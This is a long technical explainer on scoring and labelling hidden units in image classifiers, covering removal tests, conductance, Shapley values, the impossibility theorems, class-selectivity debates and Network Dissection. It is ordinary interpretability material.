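A gradient can be wrong only if it was miscalculated, and the same is true of the change in output when b is removed. Conductance, DeepLIFT, LRP and Shapley values divide up an output, and no measurement reveals b's true share. Testing a share requires deriving a prediction from it and checking that prediction. The usual prediction is that removing a group of units will lower the output by the sum of their scores.

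The small network has seven groups of units to remove, so we can check them all.

| Units removed | Actual fall in output | Gradient × activation | Conductance | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| c | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| a and b | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| a and c | −1 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| b and c | −1 | −1 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| All three | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
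| Total error | | 6 | 6 | 6 |

No set of three scores could be right for every row, because the first two rows require a and b to score 0, and the fourth requires their scores to add up to 3.

Gradient times activation exactly predicts the effect of removing any single neuron, but it is off by 3 when we remove the whole layer. Conductance and Shapley values are exact for the whole layer but wrong about a and b individually. Over all seven removals, the three methods have the same total error. If we square the errors before adding them, the totals are 9 for Shapley values, 11.25 for conductance and 18 for gradient times activation, so which method does best can also depend on how we count errors.

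### One filter at a time

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested scores on Inception by switching off one filter at a time. For each of 100 images from ImageNet's validation set, they found the 10 filters with the highest conductance. They set each filter's bias to minus infinity, which makes its ReLU output zero everywhere, and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class fell. They repeated the process with the other scores.

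A similar test used 100 sentences and a CNN that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The CNN has 256 filters, each covering three to six words at a time. The table gives the correlation between each score and the measured effect of removing a filter.

| Score | Inception | Text CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
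| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues, who propose conductance, don't take the first row as evidence against it. They point out that removing filters one by one is much like computing a gradient in one large step, so the test artificially favours gradient times activation. By the Taylor argument, that product estimates the effect of removing a filter. A correlation of 0.92 therefore means that the estimate is usually good for Inception's filters. The correlation doesn't measure whether the score handles redundancy, because a pair like a and b scores 0 on both sides of the comparison and counts as a success.

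The test is better evidence against activation and influence, and Dhamdhere and colleagues mainly use it that way. The effects of removal can be positive or negative, but activation in a ReLU network is never negative. In the text CNN, they compared the absolute value of the summed effects with the sum of their absolute values. The first was much smaller for most sentences, so positive and negative effects largely cancelled.

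The −0.43 for influence means that filters with higher influence tended to support the output less. Dhamdhere and colleagues explain this by the factors that influence leaves out, including the numerical code for the words, whose entries are mostly negative. This explanation seems incomplete because, by the chain rule, the missing factors combine into the change in the filter's activation, whose sign depends on the filter's weights as well as the word codes.

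All these correlations also ignore scale, so a method whose scores were all ten times too large would still get a perfect 1. The Inception test uses only the top ten filters per image, so a filter that a method wrongly ranks lower is never tested. If each method chose its own ten, as the description suggests, the four Inception figures are based on different filters.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also counted how many filters they had to remove before Inception changed its prediction. When they chose filters by conductance, they had to remove 3.7 of the 5,484 on average. Only three of the 100 images took more than 10, and none took more than 16. When they instead removed the ten filters with the highest influence, the prediction changed for only five images. This is strong evidence against using influence to choose which filters to remove. It also fits the rescaling problem, since a filter can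 have a steep gradient but too little activation for its removal to matter. But they compared conductance only with influence, so the result doesn't show that conductance finds decisive filters better than gradient times activation does.

### Choosing filters for a new classifier

Dhamdhere and colleagues reasoned that if a score finds the filters that matter for a class, a few high-scoring filters should be enough to recognise that class. Their third test checked this without removing any filters. They chose four sets of five ImageNet classes, one of dog breeds, one of water vessels and two random. For each set, they scored the filters on about 30 images per class, kept the filters with the highest scores for any of the five classes, and trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone. They then tested it on 20 images per class. The table gives the accuracy over the four sets,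 where guessing would get 20%.

| Filters chosen by | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 87.8% |

Here conductance does better than gradient times activation, the reverse of the removal test. Its lead is 12 points with 5 filters and about 3 with 20, and the lead also varies between the sets. For one random set, which mixed matchsticks, meerkats and cheeseburgers, conductance reached 88% with 5 filters, against 68% for gradient times activation. For water vessels it reached 49%, and influence reached 45%. With so few test images, one image changes the accuracy on a single set by about a percentage point.

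An advantage of this test is that no score is defined in terms of it. But it measures whether a filter's activations help a new classifier tell five classes apart, and the original network may have used the filter differently or not at all. The test is a good guide for choosing a small set of informative filters, but it is indirect evidence that conductance divides up an output correctly.

### Removing many units at once

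Shrikumar and colleagues changed the removal test by resetting units to their activations on a black image instead of to zero, and by resetting many units together. In a CNN that classifies handwritten digits, they reset the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from those on the black image. They measured the output as the top class's logit minus the average logit. They then compared the actual change in this output with the sum of the reset neurons' scores and averaged the absolute differences.

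| Score | Error, first convolutional layer | Error, second convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Neuron Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |
| Gradient × difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |

Neuron Integrated Gradients, the efficient form of conductance, did no better than a single gradient multiplied by the change in activation. Using 100 steps instead of 10 didn't help. More steps bring the scores closer to the right total for the whole layer, but completeness doesn't guarantee accurate scores for a tenth of the layer. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from the tie because the single-gradient method fails when the output saturates, and they recommend against using that method in most cases.

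Default DeepLIFT uses the RevealCancel rule in the fully connected layers, and the error in the second layer fell by more than 40%. This is probably because RevealCancel accounts for what a ReLU would output if some of its inputs were absent. In that respect, it is more like the test than the other methods are.

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and set the weights of a random 5% of its 22,720 filters, drawn from across the network, to zero. They then measured the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. They repeated this many times and tested how well the sum of a method's scores predicted the result for each image.

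Their own method, COAR, computes its scores from such removals. It records the output after each of 100,000 random removals, then uses linear regression to fit a constant and one weight per filter, which is that filter's score. The constant plus the weights of the remaining filters gives the best linear estimate of the output. If every group in the small network were removed equally often, COAR would give scores of 1.5, 1.5 and −1, the same as the Shapley values.

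COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs on new random removals. The next best score, the effect of removing each filter alone, had a correlation of 0.34. Shah and colleagues report low correlations for conductance and internal influence on this network and on the two others they tried, a smaller ResNet and a vision transformer.

Dhamdhere and colleagues used the effect of removing one filter as the standard for judging other scores. Here that effect is itself one of the scores being tested, and it predicts the effect of removing 5% of the filters rather poorly (0.34). A score could therefore match the effect of removing each filter on its own and still mislead someone who plans to delete a thousand filters.

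COAR also has an advantage over the other methods, because it is fitted to the same kind of removal it is tested on, while they are not fitted to removals at all. The test groups are new, which rules out memorising, and the accuracy carries over to somewhat larger removals. In the smaller ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.74 when Shah and colleagues removed 10% of the filters, as in fitting, and 0.68 when they removed 15%. COAR predicts the effects of setting weights to zero, and Shah and colleagues note that this pushes activations away from their normal range instead of truly taking a filter out.

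### When the test resembles the score

Every removal test so far has favoured the score whose calculation most resembles the test. Removing one filter favours gradient times activation, removing random groups favours COAR, and fixing filters at their mean outputs, as Ghorbani and Zou did, favours Neuron Shapley.

This makes the evaluation circular. The researcher's choices of how many units to remove, what to replace them with and which output to measure largely determine which score performs best. The result supports the score only for questions about that same intervention.

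The problem is most obvious when completeness is the test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists completeness as one of several non-equivalent definitions of "faithfulness" and notes that complete methods pass this test trivially. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces how features affect one another inside an image generator, therefore checks separately whether its scores are conserved and whether they predict the effects of removing features from the original model. It warns that scores can be internally consistent and still get those effects wrong.

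Pixel scores present the same difficulty, although far more tests are available for them. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), some methods do well when the most relevant pixels are removed first and badly when the least relevant are removed first. The ranking of methods also changes with the model, the dataset and the stage of training. *NObSP* (2026) concludes that no single metric is neutral between families of attribution methods, and reports several metrics along with their biases.

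Using several metrics helps, but they still need to match how the scores will be used. Someone who wants to prune 5% of the filters should test scores by removing about 5% of them, but that result is irrelevant to choosing which filter to adjust slightly.

### Why complete scores can't predict small changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete scores can be no help in answering some questions about what happens near the current input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output responds to the feature at all. The theorems concern input features.

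The analysis covers any method that is both complete and "linear". Linear here means that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

The theorems have two premises:

1. The feature can take values on both sides of its current one, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the question is about.
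2. The models under consideration are varied enough. Whatever the output does near the current value, some model must combine that behaviour with any of a wide range of simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

The idea behind the proof is easy to see with one unit whose activation h goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 on the image. Consider three possible outputs:

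- h itself, which is still rising at h = 1;
- min(2h, 1), which is flat there;
- a function that climbs to 2 at h = 0.5 and then falls to 1 at h = 1.

All three go from 0 to 1, so completeness gives the unit a score of 1 in each case. A person who sees only the score can't tell whether a small increase in h would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this by fixing how the output behaves near the current value and changing the function further away to produce any score they choose. The score can therefore be zero even when the output depends strongly on small changes around the current value, and two models that behave identically there can have very different scores.

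Someone might use the score to decide between two descriptions of the local behaviour, such as "rising" and "falling". They have one chance of being correct when the first description is true and another when the second is true. According to the theorem, these two chances, each taken for the least favourable model, add up to at most 1. A coin toss also reaches 1, so the score can't guarantee better results than guessing. The plain gradient does better on this question because it gives the direction for small enough changes.

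This is a worst-case result, and the scores might do better on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained, among other models, ten small CNNs on each of three datasets of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. They changed sampled pixels by up to a tenth of their range and checked whether the scores could be used to tell if the change had an effect, or in which direction. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing. The plain gradient did no better on these images, although it was much more accurate on some tabular datasets. The experiments therefore agree with the theorem about complete scores, but they give no reason to switch to gradients for changes of this size in an image network.

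They recommend deciding on the question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For one feature, suppose that the output never changes faster than L times the feature, and that somewhere within a distance δ it changes by at least ε. After n runs at random values, the chance of having noticed is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each run has a 40% chance of finding the change, and five runs together have a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows quickly when features have to vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues put it at about 20,000 for ten features.

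### Treating a hidden layer as the input

A hidden layer's activations are the inputs to the rest of the network, so the same argument applies to them. Conductance is complete, and if the output is a sum of separate functions of the units, each unit's conductance is the change in its own function. The three one-unit examples above would all have a conductance of 1. So, in general, a positive conductance doesn't show that increasing the unit's activation would raise the class score.

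Whether the premises hold depends on the layer and the unit. The many layers above an early layer can compute complicated functions of its activations. The last hidden layer usually feeds the logits directly, so each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. The second premise then fails, and the theorem doesn't apply. In that layer, a unit's conductance is its weight times its change in activation, which correctly predicts the effect of resetting the unit to its baseline value, alone or with others.

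The first premise fails for a unit whose activation is the same on the baseline and the image. It also fails for a ReLU unit currently at zero, because its activation can only increase. The argument also depends on varying a unit while its neighbours stay fixed, which in a trained network may produce states that no image produces.

The theorem doesn't cover the removal tests either, if removal means returning a unit to its baseline value, because the baseline then lies inside the range of changes under discussion. A complete score exactly predicts the effect of removing a unit that acts alone. When complete scores fail these tests, it is because units interact, as a and b do.

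### Tests from 2025 and later

Few recent studies of vision models directly compare hidden-unit scores, and most of those comparisons involve scores for something other than a CNN's neurons or channels.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, studied CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They scored components that a sparse autoencoder, a second network, had extracted from a vision transformer's activations. Using 100 ImageNet classes with 50 images each, they set components to zero in order of score. In a separate test, they started with all components at zero and restored them in order of score. Activation times gradient produced the steepest fall and the fastest recovery, ahead of integrated gradients and several scores that need less computation.

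That result extends the earlier finding to a large modern model, but the test is circular in the same way, because it sets components to zero and the product approximates the effect of doing so. The components also came from the end of the network, where only a normalisation step and a projection remain before the output. These steps add little nonlinearity, so a first-order estimate is easier to get right there.

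*NeurFlow* (2025) compared methods for ranking neurons. Integrated gradients gave the highest correlations, and a variant called Gradient SHAP gave similar ones. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did worse. Knockoff, a statistical method earlier researchers had used to find important neurons, did poorly.

In *LAYA*, Vessio (2025) scored whole layers and compared the scores with how much confidence the model lost when he masked each layer in turn. For a small CNN on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.907 for integrated gradients and 0.904 for gradient times activation. For a vision transformer that classifies paintings by style, the figures were 0.432 and 0.425. The two methods nearly tied on both models, and integration also gave no gain in the digit experiment by Shrikumar and colleagues. The CNN result is weak evidence, because there were only three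 layers to rank and nearly all the methods put the same one first.

### Stability

A score would be hard to rely on if it changed greatly between two similar photographs, two reasonable baselines or two training runs of the same network. A limited search found no study that tests hidden-unit scores in CNNs for any of these changes.

The choice of baseline is likely to cause problems. In the small network, changing the baseline moved c's conductance from −1 to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients, applied to input features, generally did worse with an all-zeros baseline than with one that set every feature to its minimum. They see no way to know in advance which baseline suits a task.

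Retraining is harder to study because filter 76 in one network has no particular connection with filter 76 in a network trained from a different random start. One would first have to pair up the filters, perhaps by how similarly they respond to a set of images. Input features stay the same across networks, but Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that even their rankings can reverse when two features are strongly correlated. Units like a and b, either of which can supply the same signal, seem likely to have the same problem.

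## Whether important units are the selective ones

Researchers trying to understand a network often begin with the units that respond strongly to one class, such as a channel that is active on pictures of dogs and little else. In 2018, two groups removed units to test whether the network depends on these selective units more than on others, and their conclusions seemed to contradict each other.

### Class selectivity

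Morcos and colleagues measure how strongly a unit favours one class by averaging its activation over the images of each class. For a channel, they first average over all positions in the map. If M is the highest of these class averages and R is the mean over all the other classes, then

class selectivity = (M − R) / (M + R)

The index is 0 for a unit with the same average on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one class. A channel that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on the other classes has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index passes the rescaling test, because rescaling a unit multiplies all its averages by the same factor.

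Very different channels can have the same selectivity. CIFAR-10 has four classes of vehicle and six of animal. A channel that averages 4 on each vehicle class and 0 on each animal class has M = 4 and R = 12/9, or about 1.33, so its selectivity is also 0.5. This channel separates vehicles from animals, while the dog channel responds to everything, but more strongly to dogs. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be low for a unit that carries some information about many classes. They therefore repeated their analysis with mutual information, which can be high for such units, and got similar results.

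Selectivity, like the activation score, does not measure importance, because it ignores what later layers do with the activations. It also does not measure whether a channel has a recognisable label. "Vehicle" is a good name for the second channel despite its moderate selectivity, and a channel could respond to only one class because of a mixture of textures that nobody can describe.

### Selective units that a network can spare

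Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, and many highly selective units made almost no difference when removed. In CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

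The figure of −0.428 is hard to interpret because it combines channels from all layers. Selectivity increased with depth, and removing a channel did more damage in early layers than in later ones. These two trends would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, they found that the early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship and the later layers showed none. In the later layers, where people usually look for object detectors, selectivity therefore did not predict a channel's importance in either direction.

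They also found that batch normalisation, a training technique that standardises each channel's values, made channels less selective and networks more resistant to ablation. From their results, they suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying such units could mislead people about how it works. They noted that the results might not apply to units selective for features such as wheels, because they had tested selectivity only for classes.

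### The bed channel

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that removing selective units did little damage to overall accuracy, but they also measured the effect on accuracy for each class. In one of their networks, an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, one channel in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15.

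Overall accuracy barely reflects these losses. Each of the 365 classes has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the mean of the class drops. The losses on youth hostels and bedrooms total 38 points, which adds 38/365, or about 0.1 points, to the overall drop. Even a class that fell from 100% to 0% would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.3 points, and small gains in other classes can offset part of that.

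The bed channel was not unusual. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in the same layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, while overall accuracy always fell by less than 1 point.

However, judging a channel by its largest drop among hundreds of classes makes every channel seem to matter to some class, because some classes lose accuracy by chance. Suppose removing a channel has no real effect on any class but changes the answers on 4% of images, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. With 200 test images per class, as in the place data, a class's accuracy typically shifts by about 1.4 points, and the largest drop among the 365 classes is about 4 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images for each of its 1,000 classes, so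 the largest drop there would be about 10 points.

Noise of this size can't explain the result for beds. The drops are too large, and two kinds of place that are full of beds would be unlikely to stand out by chance. But the measured drop is probably an overestimate for any class chosen because it fell the most. Using half of the images to find the worst-hit class and the other half to measure its drop would avoid this.

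Zhou and colleagues included a control that helps with this problem. They randomly rotated a layer's activations, so that each new direction mixed all the channels, and then removed these directions one at a time. The worst-hit class usually lost less accuracy than when they removed a real channel. Picking the worst class exaggerates the drop in both cases, so the comparison is better evidence than the drops themselves that class information is concentrated in individual channels.

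### How well selectivity predicts class damage

Zhou and colleagues found that more selective channels tended to cause a larger drop in their worst-hit class. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), two of whom had worked on the original study, put the correlation at about −0.22 and called it significant but relatively weak. The minus sign presumably comes from counting a drop as a negative change. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

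Selectivity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the largest class drop (0.22 squared is about 0.05). The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because the noise that exaggerates the largest drops also tends to weaken their correlation with anything else. Even so, someone who picks a highly selective channel can't assume that any class depends on it.

The class hurt most by removing a unit is not always the one the unit responds to most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the worst-hit class from a channel's selectivity for every class. It was right for only 38% of channels from networks it had not seen, though this is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

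As an alternative to selectivity for predicting importance, Barrett and colleagues pointed to the sum of a filter's absolute weights, which pruning studies had found to be one of the best signals. In Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, this sum was related to both the overall drop in accuracy and the largest drop for any class. But it fails the rescaling test, and weight size seems to be a poor guide to the importance of individual weights. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, ranked individual weights by size and by how much accuracy changed when they set each one to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by at most about 25%, compared with the 10% expected for unrelated rankings. The overlap may be low partly because of ties, since removing a single weight often changes few or no answers. This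 result also doesn't contradict the findings for filters, which contain many weights.

### Removing the units behind a class

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed sets of channels chosen for a class from the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 trained on the same 365 kinds of place. For each class, they ranked the layer's 512 channels by how much removing each one alone reduced the network's ability to tell that class from the rest. They ranked the channels on training images and tested the removals on validation images, so they did not measure the drop on the same images they used to choose the channels.

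For "ski resort", the top four channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy on the class from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the results for larger sets.

| Channels removed | "Ski resort" against the rest (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
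| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network almost lost the ability to recognise ski resorts, but its accuracy across all classes barely fell. The other classes followed the same pattern. Removing the top 20 channels for a class left its accuracy at 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

This is stronger evidence for class-specific importance than the largest drop from removing a single channel. But silencing the rival classes probably contributed to the result in the last row, as with Leino and colleagues' one-class experts.

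Bau and colleagues chose these channels by the effect of removing them, not by selectivity. Snow and trees appear in many kinds of places, so a channel that detects them may have low class selectivity and still be essential for recognising ski resorts. The experiment is therefore evidence that a class can depend on a few channels, but it doesn't show that the most selective channels are the most important.

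### Do networks need selective units to learn?

Removing a unit from a trained network shows how that network performs without it, but not whether the network needed selective units to learn, because all the other weights were trained with the unit in place. If something had prevented units from becoming selective, training might have found another solution that worked just as well, or it might have failed. Redundancy can also hide a need for selective units, because each one may be dispensable on its own.

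In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) therefore changed selectivity during training. They minimised

loss = usual classification loss − α × mean selectivity

where the mean is over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective for the network to classify anything.

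Penalising selectivity did little harm. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network, and it suffered only when selectivity was reduced further. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested on Tiny ImageNet, down to about 25% at the highest.

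Penalizing selectivity in single units could simply move it into combinations of units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective weighted sums of units. The selectivity of these sums also fell as the penalty increased, so it had not simply moved into combinations. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the most selective sums stayed about equally selective whatever the penalty. Close to the output, the network seems to need class information in some form, though not necessarily in single units.

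These experiments show that a CNN can learn to classify images well with units that are much less selective than those it would normally develop. The selective units in an ordinary network may still be useful, since that network may have come to rely on them. The gain in accuracy on Tiny ImageNet also doesn't prove that selectivity was reducing accuracy, because many kinds of added penalty improve accuracy on new images.

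*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) found that the timing of the penalty mattered in ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images and then fell over the next few passes, except in the last of the network's four main blocks. A strong penalty on the first three blocks (α = −20) caused lasting damage to accuracy when it applied from the start. When it began after the first pass, the network did almost as well as one without a penalty.

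Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective units in the early and middle layers are needed at the start of training and are mostly unnecessary afterwards. Ablating units in a finished network could not have revealed this. However, the evidence that these units are needed early is not decisive. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first few epochs also hurt the network, so early training may be sensitive to any large extra term in the loss. When the penalty on selectivity was weak (α = −1), its starting time made little difference.

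They also removed channels from the trained networks in order of selectivity. This did less damage than removing channels at random in the first three blocks, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues, but more damage in the last block. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship in later layers, but they removed channels one at a time, which could miss the importance of selective channels that can compensate for one another.

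### What both sides can accept

Zhou and colleagues consider their findings compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, and the later experiments support this. Both sides can accept that a trained CNN rarely needs any single selective unit for its overall accuracy, that removing one can still badly reduce accuracy on a few classes, and that selectivity is too weak a guide to identify the units that will do so. A claim that a unit is important therefore has to be specific to a class or set of images, and it has to be tested by removing the unit or by a comparable method.

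Zhou and colleagues still see the class-specific damage as a reason to study individual units, while Leavitt and Morcos prefer to study patterns across many units, because networks can do well with hardly any selectivity in single ones. The bed channel and the low-selectivity networks both exist, so the better approach probably depends on the network and on whether the goal is to explain errors on bedrooms or how the network classifies images in general.

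*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports similar results for a general-purpose audio model. Removing class-specific neurons affected classification more than removing random ones. Removing 26 neurons shared by "classical" and "jazz" made the model better at recognising country and pop. In an overall average, such gains would offset losses on other classes.

### Are important units easier to interpret?

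Bau and colleagues have some evidence that people can name important units more easily than the rest, in which case a high score would at least help them find units worth examining. For each channel in the last convolutional layer of their VGG16, they counted the classes for which it was among the four most important channels. Channels that were important to more classes tended to match a visual concept, such as an airplane or a tree, more closely.

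The channels that were easiest to name were important to many classes, which is nearly the opposite of being selective for one. This is probably because objects such as trees help to distinguish many kinds of place. Zhou and colleagues found something similar in AlexNet, where a channel's class selectivity was more closely related to its largest class drop than its match with a concept was. But both studies measured how well channels matched a fixed list of concepts, so a channel that detects something not on the list would count as hard to interpret.

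In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could predict where features from six vision transformers would be active. They used sparse autoencoders to extract the features, which are directions across many units rather than single neurons. For each of 559 images, they selected the three features with the highest gradient times activation for the model's prediction. Participants saw examples of what activated a feature, then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. Median scores ranged from 71 to 86 depending on the model, on a scale where chance is 50.

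People can therefore often recognise what high-scoring features respond to, at least well enough to locate it. But Colin and colleagues did not test low-scoring features, so their results don't show that important features are easier to interpret than unimportant ones. They also excluded features that were active on more than a tenth of the image patches, and such features may be harder to interpret.

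In a second task, participants described features in their own words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, even though these features had the lowest location scores and the least agreement between participants' descriptions.

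## Finding out what a unit responds to

Two networks could have identical upper layers but different lower layers, so that one hidden unit detects fur in the first network and snow in the second. When shown a photograph of a husky in the snow, both networks might happen to have the same activation for every unit in that hidden layer. The upper layers would then do the same calculation and produce the same output.

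Gradient times activation gives the unit the same score in both networks, because the gradient depends only on the layer's activations and on the upper layers. Setting the unit to zero also changes both outputs by the same amount. If the score is 2.5 in both networks, nobody can use it to work out which network detects fur. Conductance and ablation to the mean could give different scores, because they also depend on the unit's activations on other images, but nobody could work out from a score of 2.1 instead of 2.5 that the unit detects snow.

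Testing more images would distinguish the two networks. A husky on a sofa activates the unit in the fur network, and an empty ski slope activates it in the snow network. This still doesn't prove that "fur" is the right label, since the unit might respond to any fine, hairy texture. A shaggy carpet would be a good next test, though any one image rules out only some of the possible labels.

Methods for labelling units do this on a large scale. They record a unit's activations on many images and look for a description that fits.

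### Strongly activating images and synthesised ones

The simplest method is to sort a dataset by how strongly each image activates a channel and look at the top few images. A channel has a value at every position, so one has to choose how to combine these values into a single score per image. The sum favours images that contain the channel's preferred pattern in many places, while the maximum favours images with one strong example of it.

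Whole images can mislead because people notice whatever is most striking. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe a channel whose top images included a bird with a red dot on its head and a drill giving off blue sparks. They say the dot and the sparks distracted them. When they cropped each image to the part that could affect the most active neuron and computed a heat map for it, they found that the channel responded to stripes on the bird's breast and to the hair-like shape of the sparks.

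One can also synthesise an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to increase the unit's activation. This is useful when two things always occur together in the dataset. If every husky stands in snow, the top images can't show whether the unit responds to fur or snow, but a synthesised image might contain only one of them. Without further constraints, the procedure tends to produce unrecognisable patterns that activate the unit strongly. Researchers therefore penalise fine-grained noise, require the activation to stay high when the image is shifted or rotated slightly, or train another model to keep the image realistic. Even so, people tend to find the results harder to interpret than real photographs.

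### Overlap with labelled regions

With either kind of image, a person still has to supply the label. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step with a dataset called Broden, in which the pixels of each image carry labels such as "cat", "leg" or "black". For each channel, the method works as follows:

1. Run the network on all the images and find the threshold that the channel's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
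2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the regions above the threshold.
3. For each concept, compare the marked regions with the labelled ones over the whole dataset, using the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one.
4. Give the channel the concept with the highest IoU, as long as it is above 0.04.

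Suppose the images have a million pixels in total, so the channel's marked regions cover 5,000 of them. Of these, 3,000 show dogs and 4,500 show animals of any kind, including the dogs.

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Shared with the channel | Pixels in either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 20,000 | 3,000 | 22,000 | 0.136 |
| Animal | 60,000 | 4,500 | 60,500 | 0.074 |

The channel gets the label "dog", although "dog" covers only 60% of its marked regions and "animal" covers 90%. "Animal" has a lower IoU because many animal pixels don't activate the channel.

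The critique *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best example units shown by Bau and colleagues have an IoU of at most 30%, and that only a small fraction of units in their most interpretable network exceed 4%. These values are low partly because the threshold limits how much of a concept's area a channel can cover. In the dog example, the IoU would be only 5,000/20,000 = 0.25 even if all 5,000 marked pixels showed dogs.

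The cut-off of 0.04 is a more serious weakness. In the example, the channel would count as a dog detector even if only about 960 of its 5,000 marked pixels showed dogs, and the label would not explain the other 81%. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The cut-off is therefore adequate for comparing networks, but passing it is weak evidence that an individual channel's label is right.

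Human raters also checked the labels. They saw 15 image patches that strongly activated a channel of an AlexNet trained on scenes, and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The test covered only channels for which raters had agreed with an earlier description written by a person. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, mainly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early channels detect.

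In another experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether single channels match concepts better than mixtures of channels do. They rotated the last convolutional layer at random, so that each new unit mixed all 256 channels. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network can make the same predictions whether or not its hidden units match recognisable concepts.

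### Matching units to words

Labelling pixels takes a lot of work and limits the method to concepts that somebody thought of in advance. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this labelling by using CLIP, the family of models that match images with text. CLIP-Dissect needs only a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, usually the 20,000 most common in English.

First, CLIP scores how well each word fits each image, which gives a table with a row for each image and a column for each word. Next, the network being studied processes the same images, and the method records the channel's mean activation on each one. The method then compares these activations with each column of the table and picks the word whose column matches best.

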